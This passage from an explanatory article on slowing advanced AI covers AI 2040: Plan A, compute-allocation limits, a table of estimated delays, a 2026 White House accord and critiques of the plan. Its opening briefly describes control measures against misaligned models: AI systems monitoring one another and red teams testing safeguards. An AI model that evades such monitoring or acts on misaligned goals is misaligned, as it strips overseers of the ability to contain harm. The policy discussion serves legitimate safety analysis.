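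Kokotajlo also suggests two technical protections. Developers could have separately trained AI systems watch one another, and teams of people could keep trying to defeat the safeguards. These measures would limit the harm a misaligned model could do while researchers were still learning to align it.

### Using state power to slow AI down

In 2026 several people proposed that governments use their power to delay advanced AI. The most ambitious plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban the rapid development that would follow if AI automated its own research, and laboratories publish their methods so that safety researchers and other governments can check them. Several companies and countries reach a similar level of AI, and development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI systems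 match top human experts. The pause continues if alignment is still unsolved.

Other proposals would slow American companies by limiting how they use their chips. Dean and Larsen give an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave no more than 5% for capability research. It has also suggested making companies do their research with nine-month-old models, or capping the risk each company may create per month.

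The table compares these delays with the time a crash project might save. All except the last come from Gan's equations and start from an 18-month takeoff.

| Government action | Effect on the arrival date |
|---|---|
| Pooling the leading laboratories' chips (4.5× compute) | 7 months earlier |
| Apollo-sized purchase (1.34× compute) | 1.6 months earlier |
| 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff | 5 months later |
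| Cutting capability research from 66% to 20% of compute | 7 months later |
| Reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | 15 months later |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About 10 years later, for superintelligence |

A limit on research could therefore add about as much time as pooling the chips would remove. It would cost the government far less than an Apollo-sized programme, although companies would lose research time. The United States could probably impose a seven-month delay alone without losing its lead, but a 15-month delay would exceed the year China might need to catch up. Kokotajlo expects less danger of China catching up, because he thinks its progress depends heavily on American progress. He would have the United States regulate first and then invite China to match it.

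Nothing like this is in force. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal safety checks and outside audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if the audits led every company to raise its safety share to 25%, the companies would also race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

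Ten extra years under Plan A would give serial research far more time than any of the other measures, but the plan would be hard to sustain. It lets companies continue to buy chips, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. If the agreement then failed, the rapid development it was meant to prevent would happen about 25 times as fast. The plan would let each side destroy the other's new data centres if the other cheated, but Forethought doubts that either government would do so, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting methods improve slowly, since a government could allow more chips later but would struggle to get rid of them.

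A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement had the opposite concern, that researchers might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Publishing research openly would make that method available to everyone, and limits on data centres would not stop people from using it. The plan would restrict dangerous algorithms, but the restrictions depend on governments spotting the danger in time.

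The plan puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo says that even if they did, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 15%.
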